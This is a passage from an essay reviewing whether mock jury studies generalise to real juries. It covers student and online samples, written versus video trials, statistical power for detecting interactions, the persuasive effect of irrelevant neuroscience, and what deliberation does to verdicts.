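If the question is empirical, researchers have to vary the feature that worries critics and see whether the result changes, rather than just judge how closely a simulation resembles a trial. Bornstein's 1999 review collected tests that varied the participants or the way the case was presented, and most found no difference. Simulations in *Law and Human Behavior* had, if anything, become less realistic over 20 years, but Bornstein concluded that "it may not matter much".

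But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Suppose that an expert's doctorate adds 10 percentage points to the conviction rate among students and nothing among other adults. A researcher recruits 200 students and 200 other adults, and presents half of each group with an expert who has a doctorate and the other half with one who doesn't. If about half of all participants convict, the estimated difference between the two effects will have a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 10 points, which is as large as the true difference. The researcher therefore has only about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the effects.

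To raise that chance to 80%, the researcher would need more than 3,000 participants. If two dozen teams each ran the study with 400 people, about 20 of them would report no significant interaction even though one existed. A count of such studies would look like strong support for using students. Researchers would learn more by estimating how much the effects differed and how large a difference the data could not rule out.

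These tests also compare simulations only with other simulations. If students who read a summary respond to an expert as older adults who watch a video do, both groups may still differ from a sworn jury. Bornstein acknowledges that he found no experiment that varied both the participants and the medium, so a problem that arises only from a particular combination could have gone unnoticed. He also called for more research on deliberation and consequences. In 2005, he and McCabe wrote that researchers, including themselves, had mostly ignored the lack of real consequences.

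MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, gives a more confident defence. He separates three dimensions of realism:

- how closely the case materials resemble an actual trial
- how closely the participants resemble the people in a real jury pool
- how closely the psychology of judging a fictional case resembles that of reaching a verdict on real people

On materials and participants, MacCoun relies on Bornstein's review, and suspects that efforts to maximize realism have "more to do with research marketing than scientific validity". He estimates that a junior researcher could run three or four simple experiments for the cost of one with a re-enacted trial, volunteers from a jury pool and deliberations in a courthouse. Less expensive methods can allow larger samples, and so more precise results. In the research on experts, 54 people watched Cooper, Bennett and Sukel's hour-long video,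 while 1,853 people read the written DNA cases across three experiments.

The few comparisons between real and hypothetical decisions had produced conflicting results, so MacCoun turned to theory to consider how judging a real case might affect jurors' reasoning. He found no compelling reason to expect that real and mock jurors reason differently in kind rather than in degree.

One of his arguments concerns the standard of proof. Real jurors might require stronger evidence than mock jurors because a wrongful conviction would do real harm. In standard decision theory, a juror who wants to minimize expected costs should convict if

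probability of guilt > C / (C + A)

where C is the cost of convicting an innocent person and A is the cost of acquitting a guilty one. If C is nine times A, the juror should convict only when guilt is more than 90% likely. A real trial raises C, but as MacCoun points out, it also raises A, because a guilty person may go free. If both costs become a hundred times larger, the threshold is still 90%.

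The threshold for conviction changes only if real consequences make wrongful conviction seem worse relative to wrongful acquittal, or the reverse. MacCoun sees no reason to expect this, although he accepts that it is an empirical question. One plausible reason is that jurors may feel more directly responsible for imprisoning an innocent person than for releasing a guilty one, and this feeling may be weak when both people are fictional.

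Accountability might also affect real jurors, who, as Bornstein and McCabe note, face the parties in open court, answer to a judge and may have to talk to the lawyers afterwards. Research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock suggests that people who expect to answer for a decision reason more carefully if they don't know what their audience thinks, and move towards the audience's view if they do. MacCoun replies that jurors rarely face an audience with a single view, because one-sided cases tend to end in settlements or plea bargains before trial. This may explain why jurors would not simply give in to public opinion, but it is a weaker reply to the suggestion that accountability makes them more careful, since Lerner and Tetlock expect that effect when the audience's views are unclear.

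MacCoun's argument is least convincing for expert persuasion. The two-route theory predicts that motivated listeners rely less on the source of a message, as they did in the 1981 experiment on comprehensive exams. If real jurors are more motivated than mock jurors, an expert's credentials or fee may influence them less.

MacCoun replies that most tests of the theory examine reactions to consumer advertising, while the mock jury task is highly engaging. He cites a 2004 study by Donna Shestowsky and Leonard Horowitz, in which even mock jurors with relatively little motivation to scrutinize the evidence were sensitive to the quality of the arguments. But people can respond to good arguments and impressive credentials at the same time, so the study doesn't show that credentials would have the same effect in court. It also isn't very reassuring that mock and real jurors differ only in degree.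 If credentials add 20 points to the conviction rate in a simulation and one point in court, the simulation gets the direction right but is little use for estimating how much credentials matter.

Finally, MacCoun argues that data from real trials can mislead too. Court records had suggested that juries award more compensation against wealthy defendants, the supposed "deep-pockets" effect. MacCoun thinks the pattern probably arose because wealthy defendants were often corporations, which differ from individuals in ways other than wealth. He wants researchers to combine experiments, court records, interviews and shadow juries, because each method has different weaknesses. A sceptic could agree with much of this, since comparing an experiment with other evidence is a way of validating it. But MacCoun would not require every simulation to pass that test before anyone used it.

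### Different standards for different purposes

The psychologist Douglas Mook questioned the demand for external validity in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, arguing that many experiments are not meant to predict what people will do outside the laboratory. Some test whether a theory's prediction holds under chosen conditions, and others show that something can happen. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's research on infant monkeys, which preferred clinging to a soft cloth "mother" over a wire one that gave milk. Captive monkeys with artificial mothers are not typical, but their behaviour was good evidence against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because of food.

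The finding by Kovera and colleagues that standard expert testimony made mock jurors less sensitive to a child's behaviour can serve a similar purpose. Anyone who believes that expert information always helps lay people use evidence has to explain this result, however unrepresentative the participants were. The result does not show how often real experts have the same effect, nor does it refute the narrower claim that expert information always helps sworn juries that deliberate. Mook's argument therefore works best when an experiment tests a broad claim about people in general.

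Koehler and Meixner (2014), in *Jury Simulation Goals*, apply similar reasoning to jury research. Drawing on Pennington and Hastie (1981), they distinguish three goals: developing theory, describing how juries perform and improving the jury process. In their view, researchers who mainly want to develop theory should concentrate on internal validity, while those who want to describe real juries or persuade policymakers to change the process should also consider external and ecological validity. They warn that descriptive or policy research that neglects these will have less influence on courts.

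The studies of expert persuasion also had different goals. The PCB trial was mainly a test of theory, so its main requirements were that the two versions of the testimony differed in complexity and that the groups were otherwise alike. The experiment with blinded experts clearly bears on reform. A court considering blinding would want to know whether it affects real verdicts, and by how much. An effect on mock jurors who watch a trial online might not justify the expense if it disappeared in the jury room.

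People can also use a study for a purpose its researchers did not have in mind, as when a lawyer cites a test of theory on students as if it described juries. Koehler and Meixner's distinction gives the judge a reason to be careful, but the judge still needs the kind of evidence that sceptics and defenders are arguing about to decide whether the result happens to be true of juries.

A theory can sometimes help apply a result to a new setting. For example, if people rely on credentials when they cannot follow an argument, and jurors in a technical trial cannot follow the argument, then credentials should influence those jurors. This reasoning requires the theory to be correct and the trial to meet its conditions, but the experiment does not have to resemble the trial. Someone applying a jury finding to annotators would have to reason in much the same way, since their aim is not to describe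 or reform juries.

Diamond recommends a practical compromise. As Bornstein describes it, researchers first run "Stage One" studies with easy methods, such as student participants and brief written trials. They then replicate the results in "Stage Two" with more representative methods, such as videotaped trials and participants who are real jurors or other adults from the community. This lets researchers try many ideas cheaply and spend most of the money on the promising ones. Bornstein recommends the approach particularly to researchers who want their findings to have practical applications.

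The two-stage programme protects against false positives much better than against false negatives. If an effect appears only in a long trial or among older adults, the first stage may not detect it, in which case nobody will run the second. For example, a meta-analysis that Bornstein cites found that authoritarian attitudes were more closely related to judgments of the defendant in live trials than in less realistic simulations. A researcher who began with a small written study could easily have missed the relationship. Researchers can reduce this risk by sometimes running the second stage after a null result, especially when they have reason to think realism would strengthen the effect. Even a successful second stage leaves some questions open, because the verdict is still not real, even with videotape and older participants.

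Other researchers have drawn up standards for individual studies. Millar and colleagues acknowledge that mock jury research has limited ecological validity, but value the control it gives researchers. For their review, they used a general quality scale for survey studies and added eight criteria of their own:

- a representative sampling pool
- participants who are eligible for jury service
- a power analysis, which calculates how many participants the study needs
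- judgments of guilt
- the presentation of the materials
- manipulation checks, which test whether participants noticed the feature that the researchers varied
- the outcome measure
- the reliability of any alternative outcome measure

Three reviewers scored each source independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion or, if necessary, by majority vote. They excluded no source for poor quality. The criteria cover much of what concerned Diamond about participants, materials and measures. The power analysis also addresses a weakness in the defenders' evidence, since finding no difference is weak evidence when a study has too few participants. But none of the eight headings mentions deliberation or real consequences.

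Minimum standards such as these help readers recognize a poorly designed study, but they cannot establish that a well-designed study's results apply to real juries. A study could have eligible jurors, clear materials and a large sample and still be wrong about people who deliberate over a real case. A crude study may also be right, as when Fontaine and Kiger's odd result with students recurred among older adults. To know how much weight each standard deserves, researchers would need evidence about which features change results and when, which Diamond found missing in 1997.

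### Where the views part

Sceptics and defenders disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. Sceptics regard a result as unproven for real juries until someone validates it, while defenders will use it with some caution unless someone finds an important difference between mock and real juries. On the purpose-based view, the choice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A researcher who follows up a false result may lose a year's work, whereas a court that relies on one may affect someone's life or liberty. But a court can also do harm by ignoring a true finding, so this view doesn't always favour the sceptics.

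The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and it concerns four points:

- Participants and materials. Defenders think the available comparisons largely justify using students and written summaries. The sceptical reply is that small studies could easily miss a difference in how strongly people respond to an expert.
- Deliberation. An expert's effect on individual jurors might disappear, persist or grow when they discuss the case. Two of the three courts named the lack of deliberation as a weakness, and much of the research on experts omits it.
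- Consequences. MacCoun doubts that real stakes change jurors' reasoning in kind. For sceptics, the knowledge that a verdict will affect nobody is a defect that no amount of realistic staging can remove.
- Agreement with field data. Konecni and Ebbesen want researchers to validate simulations before asserting that they apply to the legal system. MacCoun regards court records and interviews as fallible too, so if they conflicted with an experiment, he would not automatically conclude that the experiment was wrong.

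## Student samples and written summaries

Two of the most frequent complaints about jury simulations are that the participants are students and that the trial is a few pages of text. According to *Growth and maturation in psychology and law*, both were true of the typical jury study of the late 1960s and early 1970s. College students read a brief description of a criminal trial, answered some questions and generally recommended a sentence. If the defendant's sex or social class significantly affected their answers, researchers usually took this as evidence that juries could not be impartial, and one review of such studies was titled "Justice Needs a New Blindfold".

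Bornstein counted 113 jury simulations published in *Law and Human Behavior* between 1977 and 1996. Of these, 65% used students and 55% presented the case in writing, as a summary or a transcript. Only two had participants watch live actors. The share using students rose over time, and videotaped trials became slightly rarer even as video equipment became cheaper. Bornstein also checked four other journals for 1992 to 1996, and in three of them most simulations used students and written cases.

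### Students and other adults

Bornstein found 26 studies that compared the judgments of students and other adults. The adults came from voter rolls, jury pools or the local community, and were always older and more varied than the students. The two groups differed on average in their verdicts or awards in only five studies. Students were more lenient towards the defendant in two murder cases and a robbery, and awarded more compensation in civil cases about illegal searches. In a study of self-defence, however, students accepted the defence less often than other adults in one of three cases.

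Other research may explain why the averages are so similar. In a 1980 study that Bornstein cites, nine demographic characteristics together accounted for only 8% of the variation in mock jurors' verdicts in a murder case. If characteristics such as age predict verdicts so weakly, a demographically unrepresentative sample can still convict at roughly the same rate as a representative one.

Some of the 26 comparisons of students with other adults are weaker tests than they seem. In several experiments by Norman Finkel and colleagues, the student participants recruited the other adults. In one, on the insanity defence, the students were 20 years old on average and the other adults 45, and the two groups' verdicts did not differ. But students probably often recruit relatives and friends, who may resemble them in education and outlook more than a jury pool would.

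*Mock Juror Sampling Issues in Jury Simulation Research*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Bornstein and colleagues, compares students with other adults across 53 studies (40 on criminal cases and 13 on civil ones) with 17,716 participants in total. The two groups did not differ significantly in guilty verdicts, ratings of culpability or awards of damages. Some differences appeared in sentences and in judgments of civil liability, but they were small or contradictory. On liability, for example, the difference ran in one direction for yes-or-no verdicts and in the other for rating scales.

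The researchers also looked for moderators, features of the studies associated with a larger or smaller difference between the samples. Most had weak and inconsistent effects, but the medium of the trial was an exception. This is interesting because Bornstein's earlier review had found no experiment that varied both the sample and the medium. But unlike such an experiment, a meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once, so the studies that used video may also have used different kinds of cases.

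Together, the two reviews are good evidence that students and other adults reach similar verdicts on average. But researchers who study expert persuasion need to know whether an expert changes the minds of both groups by the same amount.

### How equal averages can hide unequal effects

An invented example shows why the averages cannot answer this. Suppose that researchers present a case to students and to other adults, with or without an expert for the prosecution, and get these conviction rates:

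| | Without the expert | With the expert | Average | Effect of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 45% | 55% | 50% | 10 points |
| Other adults | 35% | 65% | 50% | 30 points |

Both groups convict half the time on average, so there is no main effect of sample, and the study would count among those that found no difference between students and other adults. But the expert's effect is three times as large among the other adults.

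Researchers can test for this directly by comparing the two effects, and a short calculation shows how many more people they need. Suppose that N people take part in equal groups, and that σ is the standard deviation of their answers, which is about 0.5 for a verdict when half of them convict. The main effect of the expert is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. Its standard error is

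√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between two such effects, so it involves four averages, each based on N/4 people. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the researcher needs four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect.

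In the example, the expert adds 20 points on average across the two groups, and the effects in the two groups differ by 20 points. The researcher would need about 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 800 for the same chance of detecting the difference between the groups (the interaction). If the interaction were half as large as the average effect, detecting it would take sixteen times as many participants as detecting the average effect, rather than four times as many.

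Bornstein did consider interactions, and found that only two of the 26 studies reported one that involved the sample. He called this "strong evidence" that features of a trial affect students and other adults in the same way, but the arithmetic makes it weaker than that. One of the two exceptions, a 1990 study by Cutler, Penrod and Dexter, tested ten features of an eyewitness's testimony and found that two affected experienced jurors and students differently. The jurors responded more than the students to whether the witness had looked through books of mugshots and whether the robber had shown a weapon.

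The two significant interactions may not be real, because ten independent tests would produce two or more significant results about 9% of the time by chance alone. The eight null results are not very informative either. *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors* (Hicks, 2017) reports 129 jurors and 321 students. With groups of that size, a feature's effect on a yes-or-no verdict would have to differ by about 29 percentage points between jurors and students for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

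Bornstein also describes two 1997 experiments by Halverson and colleagues that bear on how people respond to someone in authority. Mock jurors heard an audiotape of a drunk-driving trial. The researchers varied whether the written instructions were standard or easier to understand, and whether the judge who read them aloud believed the defendant was guilty. The judge's words didn't depend on this belief, so only the judge's manner could convey it. In the first experiment, nearly all the participants were students, and neither the type of instructions nor the judge's belief affected their verdicts. The second experiment included adults from the community, and the judge's belief influenced verdicts, but only with the standard instructions.

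The two-route theory of persuasion would predict this if the older participants relied on the judge's manner when they found the instructions hard to follow. But Bornstein sensibly urges caution, because the second experiment had only 10 to 14 people in each group, and nearly half of the students in the first were still at high school, which makes them a poor guide to how undergraduates differ from other adults.

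### Whether experts persuade students less

Two of the older studies in Bornstein's review varied whether an expert testified. Cutler, Dexter and Penrod (1989) reported no significant interaction between the sample and any other variable. In Hosch and colleagues (1980), people from the community watched a live trial and students later watched a recording of it. The two groups did not differ, but Bornstein notes that the effects of sample and medium could have cancelled each other out, because the two changed together.

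A later comparison did find a difference. In *Reality check*, McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman (2010) showed a mock hearing to 138 students and 240 people chosen to be representative of jurors. The hearing was to decide on the civil commitment of a "sexually violent predator". Some American states use this procedure to detain sex offenders after their prison sentences because they seem likely to offend again. Such cases depend heavily on psychologists, who can give clinical testimony, based on professional judgment of the individual, or actuarial testimony, based on a statistical tool for estimating risk.

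Clinical testimony persuaded the representative sample more than it persuaded the students. The representative sample was also more punitive, and its members' gender affected their decisions more. The students scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and their verdicts were related to their usual style of thinking.

These results are reasonably consistent with each other. People who enjoy examining arguments may be less persuaded by a clinician's unsupported opinion. If so, research on students would underestimate how persuasive some experts are in court. This would be a serious problem for studies of credentials and other peripheral cues, because we would expect students to rely on such cues least. But the researchers could not randomly assign need for cognition, and the samples also differed in age and many other ways.

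*Just World Beliefs, Expert Psychological Testimony, and Verdicts* used three samples to study the same kind of hearing. The 534 students, jurors and members of the community watched a one-hour video in which a psychologist gave clinical or actuarial testimony. The study measured belief in a just world, the conviction that people generally get what they deserve. Attitudes towards the expert accounted statistically for the link between this belief and the decision to commit the man, whether the testimony was clinical or actuarial.

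That finding concerns how attitudes relate to decisions, not how much the expert changed each sample's decisions, so it does not contradict McCabe and colleagues. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because people who have decided to commit a man may think better of the psychologist who recommended it. One strength of the design is that participants gave a decision after the opening statements and another at the end, so the researchers could see who had changed their minds during the trial.

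One direct comparison therefore suggests that students respond less than representative mock jurors to a certain kind of expert. It is more relevant to expert persuasion than dozens of studies that compare conviction rates, but it needs replicating, preferably in an ordinary criminal trial, because jurors in commitment hearings, unlike most jurors, have to predict what someone will do rather than decide what they did.

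### Online volunteers

Many researchers now recruit mock jurors online. Online samples can include people of all ages and occupations, which solves the most obvious problem with student samples. However, participants at home may not pay attention, and they may answer differently than they would with other people in the room.

Maeder, McManus and Yamamoto (2018), in *Methodology matters*, gave a written robbery trial to Canadian students and other Canadian adults, with some of each group taking part online and some in a laboratory. The defendant was White, Black or Aboriginal Canadian. Online participants were no more likely than laboratory participants to fail questions about what they had read, but they were more lenient towards the White defendant. Maeder and colleagues suggest that the presence of a researcher or other participants in the laboratory affected how far people expressed racial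 bias. If so, the laboratory results may be the distorted ones, although jurors also decide in the presence of others.

The effect of a courtroom reform can also depend on whether people take part online or in person. *Quality-checking the new normal*, a 2023 article on online jury research, describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tested a remedy for implicit bias. Overall, online and in-person participants gave similar verdicts. But in-person participants who received the remedy were more likely to convict and gave harsher sentences, while the remedy made no difference online.

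The main experiment in *Quality-checking the new normal* tested whether online participants could cope with a more realistic trial. The researchers recruited 207 American adults through Mechanical Turk and paid them $5 each. Participants either watched a 40-minute video with professional actors or read the script, which was about 13 pages long and included the actors' photographs. The defendant had killed a police officer and claimed self-defence.

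Attention was a problem, especially with the video. The researchers removed 31 responses that seemed to come from bots, for example because the reasons given for the verdict were nonsensical or copied from the trial. Among the remaining participants, 78% of readers but only 54% of viewers passed all four attention and memory checks. Only six people failed the standard check, which told them to select the number 7, so that check alone would have identified few of the people who were not following the trial. The researchers suspect that some viewers started the video and did something else.

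After the researchers also removed everyone who failed more than one check, 139 people were left. Verdicts did not differ significantly between video and transcript, but with so few people, the experiment could not rule out a difference of about 15 percentage points in either direction. The exclusions also weaken the comparison. Judging from the published group sizes, the researchers dropped about 28% of the viewers and 14% of the readers for inattention, so the remaining groups may not have been as similar as random assignment had made them.

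Holding mock juries online can also change who takes part. In *Virtually the same?* (2026), researchers recruited 317 community members in the same way for mock juries that met in person or by video. The virtual jurors were younger, wealthier and more educated, although the two kinds of jury behaved similarly in most respects. Volunteers of either kind may differ from people a court has summoned, but whether they do is disputed in England and Wales.

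Researchers who recruit online no longer depend on college students, but many of their participants may barely watch a long trial video, even a realistic one. Short written cases probably produce better data from people taking part at home.

### Reading testimony and watching it

Fewer studies have tested the effect of the medium than the effect of the sample. Bornstein found 11 direct comparisons, and the medium had a main effect on verdicts in only three. More realistic presentations increased convictions in a case about a stolen vehicle and in one murder case, but in another murder case people who heard an audiotape convicted less often than people who read. There is therefore no obvious way to correct the conviction rate in a written study.

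As with samples, the more important question is whether the medium alters the effects of other features. Bornstein found one instance in the 11 studies, a 1979 experiment by Eugene Borgida. Some mock jurors in a civil negligence case watched videotaped testimony, while others watched a video of someone reading the transcript aloud. Those who saw the testimony found for the plaintiff more often when there was one character witness than when there were two or four. The number of witnesses made no difference among those who heard the transcript.

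Theory also gives a reason to expect such interactions with experts. *Quality-checking the new normal* summarizes work in which Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly argued that video draws attention to the speaker, while text draws attention to the message. They found that likeable speakers were more persuasive on video and unlikeable ones in writing. Opinion change was associated with thoughts about the speaker among viewers and with thoughts about the message among readers. If the same applies in court, experiments that use written materials would underestimate the influence of an expert's manner and overestimate the influence of the argument.

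Pezdek and colleagues (2010) compared written and videotaped testimony from an expert on eyewitness memory. In their first study, people who read the testimony found it more understandable, informative and useful than people who watched it. The readers could reread the text as often as they liked, whereas the viewers saw the video once. The expert also had a flat delivery, so the researchers ran a second study with a livelier one, and the differences largely disappeared. The medium did not interact significantly with other features of the case, and the researchers concluded that either medium was acceptable for jury research.

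Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a transcript was a fair substitute for a lively expert on video but made the dull expert seem better than he or she was in person. Similarly, readers in *Quality-checking the new normal* rated the pathologist at 7.54 out of 10 on a combined measure of credibility, likeability and influence, compared with 6.87 among viewers. The researchers think the actor's delivery was responsible. Jurors respond to delivery, so a written experiment leaves out part of what makes real experts more or less persuasive.

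The clearest sign that the medium can change the effect of evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses. Hicks conducted a meta-analysis of studies that varied how well the witness could see the crime. Mock jurors should believe a witness less if the view was poor, and they made a larger adjustment in studies that used written testimony than in those that used video.

Hicks then presented the testimony of one eyewitness as a video, an audio recording, a full transcript or a summary. People in all four conditions noticed and remembered the important details and understood that a poor view made a mistake more likely, but how far they applied this to their verdicts depended on the format. *Persuasiveness and Sensitivity to Witnessing Conditions Depend on How Testimony is Presented* (2021) reports an experiment with the same four formats. The two experiments are so similar that they should probably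 not count as independent evidence. People who watched or listened convicted more often than people who read when the witness had had a poor view, but the format made little difference to the share of guilty verdicts when the view had been good.

Hearing or seeing a witness made people convict on weak testimony that they would have discounted on paper. This result comes from eyewitness testimony and may not apply unchanged to experts, but it agrees with Chaiken and Eagly's findings about speakers in general. It also suggests that written experiments may make lay people look better at judging evidence than they would be in a courtroom. Over 90% of the jury researchers in a 2016 survey said that written transcripts met minimal standards for publication. That view is probably fair for studies that compare conviction rates, but it is harder to defend for studies of how much an expert's manner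 matters relative to the argument.

### Short cases and long trials

Written cases are also usually short, and some researchers think this exaggerates the effects of whatever the experimenter varies. Hicks traces the argument to Weiten and Diamond, who warned in a 1979 review that the "sparse simplicity" of many simulations could inflate the influence of factors such as a defendant's good looks. Diamond later suggested that effects grow as simulations become simpler. A sentence mentioning an expert's doctorate is a large part of what the reader of a one-page case knows, but in a week-long trial it is one remark among thousands, and jurors may have forgotten it by the time they deliberate.

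Some results fit this account. Cutler and colleagues made 45-minute videos of a robbery trial, varying features such as the witness's stress, the presence of a weapon and how long the witness waited before identifying the robber. According to Hicks, none of these features significantly affected verdicts, and their effects were at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Written studies have often found much larger effects. In one by Geiselman and colleagues, 64.5% of participants convicted when the witness had seen the crime from five feet away in bright light, but only 25.6% did when the witness had been forty feet away in dim light and the robber had worn a hat and sunglasses.

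The problem is that these studies differ in length, medium, and how strong a contrast the researchers created. Kennedy and Haygood (1992) compared a long written transcript of a case with a short written summary. Learning that the eyewitness had poor eyesight and had not been wearing glasses reduced convictions from 42% to 19% among participants who read the transcript and from 52% to 23% among those who read the summary. The drop was 6 points larger with the summary, as the argument implies, but that difference is well within chance for about 220 people.

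Kennedy and Haygood also repeated an experiment that Elizabeth Loftus had published in 1974, using her short summaries. Loftus had found that telling mock jurors about the witness's poor eyesight made almost no difference. In the repetition, it reduced convictions from 72% to 44%. Results from the same short text differed far more between these two experiments than results differed between the long and short versions.

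The experiment with four formats also counts against length as the main explanation. People who read the full transcript read far more testimony than people who read the summary, yet both groups were more sensitive to the witness's view than those who watched or listened. Whether people read or heard the testimony seems to have mattered more than its length. However, the experiment used only one witness's testimony, and none of the experiments described here lasted much longer than an hour. The argument that effects fade over a trial of several days remains plausible and largely untested.

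A long trial might not weaken every effect, either. Someone who has listened to three days of biochemistry may be less able to follow the argument than someone who has read a page, and so may rely more on cues such as credentials. Credentials mattered more in the hour-long PCB trial than in the short written DNA cases. We would expect the opposite if short cases always exaggerated the influence of credentials, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

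### Feeling satisfied and being persuaded

The size of an effect can also depend on what the researchers ask. The best evidence comes from studies of extraneous neuroscience, meaning statements or pictures about the brain that add nothing to an explanation. For example, someone might explain a common error of judgment and then mention which part of the brain is active when people make it. If lay people find the explanation better as a result, they are responding to its scientific appearance.

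A meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). The effect varied so widely that the researchers estimated the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere between −0.22 and 0.72. They then removed eight outlying results and looked for reasons for the variation.

The effect of irrelevant neuroscience depended partly on what people were asked. When they rated how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well they thought they understood it, neuroscience raised their ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move the average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. When they said whether they agreed with the conclusion or found it convincing, the effect was 0.09 standard deviations, a move to only about the 54th percentile. Effects on verdicts and sentences were also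 weaker than effects on satisfaction, and they varied a good deal between studies.

The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is less reliable than the overall average. But it fits the DNA experiments, where ratings also changed more readily than verdicts. It is also relevant to the link in those experiments between satisfaction and guilty votes, because if satisfaction alone caused agreement, neuroscience that increased satisfaction should have increased agreement more than it did.

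Many courtroom studies involve a violent defendant with a brain abnormality, which jurors may see both as an excuse and as a sign that he will be dangerous in future. These reactions can cancel out when jurors choose the length of a prison sentence. When the choice is between death and life imprisonment, the defendant is locked up either way, and several studies have found that neuroscientific evidence makes mock jurors more likely to choose life. A null result on one outcome therefore doesn't show that the evidence had no influence.

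The average effect was also larger when the same people judged explanations with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when each person saw only one kind (0.18). In one experiment, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation when people had already seen the same material without it, but had no effect when they saw the version with the image first. Written neuroscience had a stronger effect than pictures. Jurors may hear competing experts, but they rarely see two versions of the same explanation side by side. Annotators who compare two answers on a screen are closer to the conditions in which the effect was largest.

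Fewer small studies with null results appeared than expected, which is some sign of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller. Such bias would not easily explain why satisfaction and agreement differ so much.

### What would settle the point

The most useful experiment would randomly assign both students and people from a real jury pool to read or watch the same trial, with an expert whose credentials were strong or weak and whose argument was good or bad. It would vary both credentials and argument because the medium may affect which of the two participants attend to. The researchers would collect verdicts as well as ratings and use several cases, since an effect in one murder trial may be peculiar to that trial.

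Researchers would need about 6,100 participants to estimate, to within 5 percentage points either way, how much the expert's effect differs between the samples. They would need about 25,000 to estimate equally precisely how much that difference depends on the medium, which is more than took part in all 53 studies in the 2017 meta-analysis combined.

No single laboratory is likely to manage that, but there are ways to reduce the number of people needed. One is to ask for a decision before the expert testifies, much as the study of just world beliefs did after the opening statements, and for another afterwards. If the two answers correlate at 0.7 on a rating scale, adjusting for the earlier one roughly halves the number needed. But people who have committed themselves to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and real jurors do not have to declare a view halfway through.

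Researchers could also reanalyze existing data. Most of the studies that compared students with other adults also varied some feature of the case. If the original responses were shared, researchers could calculate the effect of that feature separately for each sample and pool the differences. With 17,716 people, even a small average difference would be detectable. Only a fraction of the studies would have varied an expert's testimony, but they would at least provide an estimate of how much relying on students can distort the results, instead of a count of null results.

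## Verdicts without deliberation

Some jury researchers think that the lack of deliberation is a much greater threat to the validity of mock jury studies than the use of students. They think researchers have argued about samples and neglected how groups decide. They suspect that some of the field's basic findings would change if studies counted the verdicts of juries instead of individual jurors. The choice of sample might also matter more in groups, because students and older adults who vote the same way alone could argue differently during deliberation.

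One reason researchers leave out deliberation is that it is expensive to include. Twelve people voting alone provide twelve verdicts, while a jury of twelve provides only one. Salerno and colleagues note that many researchers also consider the expense unnecessary because they doubt that deliberation affects verdicts much. These researchers can cite two claims, that the side with the initial majority nearly always wins and that few jurors change their minds. The first claim has much better evidence.

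### The initial majority

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, 136 with mock juries and 70 with real ones. Devine and colleagues describe the initial majority's tendency to prevail as one of the most robust findings in the field. The classic evidence comes from the Chicago Jury Project, in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to find out how each jury had split on its first ballot. The majority's choice on that ballot became the final verdict over 90% of the time.

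These figures depend on jurors' memories, and jurors who know how a case ended may remember the first ballot as closer to the outcome than it was. A jury may also talk before it votes, so the first ballot may already reflect some discussion. To learn what individual-verdict studies miss, researchers need to know what jurors thought before anyone spoke.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* studied 863 people on 64 mock juries. They watched a video of a rape or assault trial and privately recorded their views before and after deliberating for up to 90 minutes. Half of the juries could decide by a simple majority, and 30 of those 32 returned the verdict that most of their members had favoured at the start.

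The other juries had to be unanimous, and their results depended on which side had the initial majority. Of the 25 that started with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted and one failed to reach a verdict. Of the six that started with a majority for conviction, one convicted and five failed to reach a verdict.

Six juries are very few, and the researchers had deliberately made the cases finely balanced. But one of the experiments that Devine and colleagues review supports the same conclusion, since its two-thirds majorities were much more successful when they favoured acquittal. Persuading eight of twelve jurors may therefore be enough for a defence expert to win the case, but not for a prosecution expert.

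### The claim that few jurors change their minds

Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo (2025), in *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, had 484 students read a rape case and decide alone. They defend this design by writing that "at best, 15%" of jurors change their minds during deliberation. Their source is *Juries in Rape Trials*, a two-page magazine article by Booth, Willmott and Boduszek (2017), but the figure there is 13% and covers only jurors in whom the researchers had identified existing biases. Booth and colleagues then drop this qualification and conclude that deliberation changed the minds of little more than one juror in ten.

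The underlying research appears in Willmott's (2018) doctoral thesis, *An Examination of the Relationship between Juror Attitudes, Psychological Constructs, and Verdict*. Willmott recruited 100 people from the electoral register to serve on nine mock juries. They watched barristers and actors re-enact a rape trial for about three and a half hours. All nine juries acquitted, five unanimously and four by majorities that allowed no more than two dissenters each, so at most eight of the 100 jurors held out for a guilty verdict.

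The Global Legal Post's *Half of rape jurors make guilty verdict before deliberation* reports that 43% of jurors in the research favoured a guilty verdict before deliberation. If that figure describes these 100 people, at least 35 of them must have accepted an acquittal they had first opposed, far more than 13%.

Two explanations are plausible. The percentages may describe different people, since Willmott also ran an experiment with 324 students. Solicitors Journal's *Half of jurors in rape cases reach guilty verdict before deliberation* doesn't settle this, because it refers to 400 volunteers from the electoral roll, which matches neither experiment. Alternatively, many jurors may have gone along with an acquittal and then recorded privately that they still thought the man was guilty. Either way, the 13% is not a reliable estimate of how many votes change in a jury room.

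The number of jurors who change sides also depends on the verdict rule. In the Scottish Government study, the share favouring a guilty verdict stayed at 32% on juries that could decide by simple majority, but fell from 33% to 20% on juries that had to be unanimous. These are net changes, so more jurors may have switched. The researchers also question whether jurors on the unanimous juries were really persuaded or gave way so the group could finish.

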